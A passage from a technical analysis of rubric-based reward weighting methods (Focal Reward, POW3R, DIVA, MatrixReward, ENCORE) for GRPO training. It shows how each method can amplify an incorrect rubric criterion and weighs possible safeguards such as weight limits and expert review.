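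Focal Reward reverses the update. C2 and C5 look almost fully learned, while C4, which the policy rarely meets, looks hard, as it can in the item-response model. C4 therefore gets nearly all the weight, and the eighth response wins every comparison. The theory behind the method doesn't cover this case, because it models a criterion's useful learning signal as growing with the room left to improve, but a reversed criterion's useful signal is negative.

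Spread-based rules do more harm when the policy gives the wrong advice about half the time. If four of the eight responses advise waiting, and C2 and C5 each still fail once, C4's share of the varying weight rises to 48% under POW3R and 53% under DIVA. Under DIVA, a response that meets C4 but neither C2 nor C5 would then score higher than one that meets C2 and C5 but doesn't advise waiting. A policy learning the outdated advice passes through this stage, so these rules add weight to C4 while the advice is becoming more common.

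When C4 is the only criterion on which the responses differ, its weight affects training only if the division is omitted. In that setting, if one of eight responses advises waiting and all eight meet the other criteria, POW3R can eventually raise C4's share of the reward from 25% to about 43%.

POW3R gives each category an equal share of the reward, which creates a separate risk. If C4 were the only accuracy criterion and the other four fell into two other categories, C4 would make up a third of the reward no matter how many points the author gave it. The limits on the factor wouldn't prevent this, because they apply only within a category.

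### How disagreement with the other criteria adds weight

In the same group, MatrixReward's formula raises C4's weight for a different reason. C2, C4 and C5 have equal spread, so their weights differ only because of their correlations. C2 and C5 have a correlation of 1 because the same response fails both. C4 has a correlation of −1 with each of them. C1 and C3 don't vary, so the method sets their correlations to zero.

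| Criterion | Sum of $1-\rho$ over the other four | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 0 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 29% |
| C5 | 0 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 29% |
| C4 | 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 43% |

Mixing in the author's weights barely changes these shares (28%, 28% and 42%), because the formula makes those weights only 3% of the mixture for this group.

MatrixReward measures each response's distance from the best observed result on every criterion, $D^+$, and from the worst, $D^-$. The reward is $D^-/(D^++D^-)$ rather than a sum of weighted scores. The eighth response is better than the worst result only on C4, so $D^-$ is proportional to 0.42. It falls short of the best result on C2 and C5, so $D^+$ is proportional to $\sqrt{0.28^2+0.28^2}$, or 0.40. Its reward is about 0.51, while the good responses get 0.49. GRPO's division then turns that small lead into a full-size update.

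A weighted sum with the same weights would still score the good responses higher, by 0.56 to 0.42. The distance squares the weights, so one large weight can outweigh two smaller ones that add up to more. But the distance seems to account for much of the method's success, since replacing it with a weighted average lowered the benchmark average from 63.02 to 59.83.

Item analysis would treat the same pattern as a reason to recheck C4, while MatrixReward treats the disagreement as new information and gives C4 more weight. Adding weight is reasonable if the criterion covers something the others miss, such as brevity in a rubric that otherwise rewards detail. The correlation alone can't show whether the criterion does this or is wrong.

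### Safety rules with widely spread scores

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about spread. Their paper, presented at the AAAI conference, combines ten general safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, into one score. A language model rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule, and the team measured how often each rule's ratings favoured the response that people had preferred. They also computed the entropy of each rule's ratings,

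$$H=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of responses with rating $z$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.84 on one of the two source datasets, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on both together. ENCORE therefore gives these rules less weight by making each rule's weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the entropy of its ratings. A rule that uses ten ratings equally often gets a factor of 0.32, and a rule that gives 90% of responses the top rating and 10% the bottom rating gets 0.85. The resulting reward model scored higher on the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, than one with equal weights.

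On yes-or-no verdicts, ENCORE's formula would do the opposite of DIVA's. It would give a factor of 1 to a criterion that every response meets, and 0.71, the lowest possible factor, to one that splits the group evenly.

Both can be right. Ratings vary partly because responses really differ and partly because the judge applies the rule inconsistently. ENCORE measures entropy once, over a whole dataset, for general rules that may have little to do with many of the prompts. If such a rule gets every rating equally often, the judge may well be applying it almost at random. The adaptive methods measure spread among responses to one prompt, on criteria that mostly belong to that prompt. If the judge applies those criteria accurately, the spread mostly reflects real differences, and the policy can't learn anything from a criterion that gives every response the same rating.

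The correlations supporting ENCORE's weighting method also come from only ten rules, so they are narrower evidence than they appear. The accompanying theorem assumes that a high-entropy rule doesn't rate better responses higher, which isn't always true. For example, a judge that used ten ratings equally often would have high entropy but could still rank every response correctly.

Neither approach would catch C4. A judge can apply it decisively, so its ratings wouldn't show the scatter that ENCORE penalizes. If one response in eight advised waiting, C4 would keep 83% of its weight.

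Variance is a less reliable guide to a criterion's usefulness when the judge makes errors. If every response meets a criterion but the judge wrongly fails one in five, the variance rises from zero to 0.16. DIVA would then give this criterion nearly two thirds of the weight of one that splits the responses evenly, although all of its variance comes from the judge's errors.

Yazdani and colleagues' corruption test fits this explanation. When they corrupted the verdicts on 30% of the criteria, POW3R and DIVA were both further from the correct update than the author's fixed points were, on all four datasets and at all three levels of corruption. On medical prompts at the middle level, the cosine with the uncorrupted advantages was 0.48 for fixed points, 0.44 for POW3R and 0.39 for DIVA. As before, simulated judge errors are only indirect evidence about wrong criteria.

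### Limiting how far the weights can move

One possible safeguard is to treat the author's points as a ceiling, so that adaptive weighting can lower a criterion's points but never raise them. A ceiling alone would not have helped in the group of eight. Focal Reward's factor $(1-P_i)^2$ never exceeds 1, so it already stays under the ceiling, yet C4 would keep most of its 5 points while C2 and C5 dropped to almost nothing. Because GRPO responds to relative weights, lowering correct criteria is as harmful as raising an incorrect one.

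Weights therefore need a lower limit as well as an upper one. If every criterion kept at least three quarters of its points, C2 and C5 would have at least 5.25 between them and would still outweigh C4 in a weighted sum. POW3R already has both limits, but they are loose enough that one criterion's weight can grow by a factor of up to 2.24 relative to another's, which is enough for C4 to outweigh C2 and C5 together. Tighter limits would slow learning on hard criteria, and nobody has measured by how much.

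Adaptive weights could also start from points that experts' votes have already reduced. This works best with POW3R and Focal Reward, which multiply the starting points, so a criterion the panel has set to zero stays at zero. MatrixReward adds its own weights to the original ones, so the criterion could regain weight unless the team deleted it from the rubric. A small but positive weight gives little protection under Focal Reward, because its factor for C4 in the group of eight is hundreds of times its factor for C2 or C5.

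MatrixReward could be changed simply by replacing $1-\rho$ with $1-|\rho|$, so that a criterion gets no more weight for opposing the others than for repeating them. In the group of eight, C2, C4 and C5 would then have equal weights before mixing, and the seven good responses would score higher than the eighth. But correct criteria that conflict with the rest would also lose their extra weight.

A team could instead use the weights to decide what a specialist should check. The criteria whose weight rises most have the most influence on the next updates, and with a capable policy they include a larger share of the wrong criteria. Checking them takes some of the specialist's time but doesn't reduce the weight of hard criteria that turn out to be right.

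No published experiment seems to have tested any of these safeguards, or the four rules themselves, on rubrics with criteria known to be wrong. POW3R's main results come from scoring responses against the same kind of rubric used in training, so a policy that learned to satisfy a wrong criterion would score higher. The general benchmarks behind Focal Reward and MatrixReward avoid that problem, but they can't show what happened on the few prompts with a wrong criterion. Tyagi and colleagues warn that any consistent bias in the judge's verdicts also affects how POW3R shifts weight among criteria.
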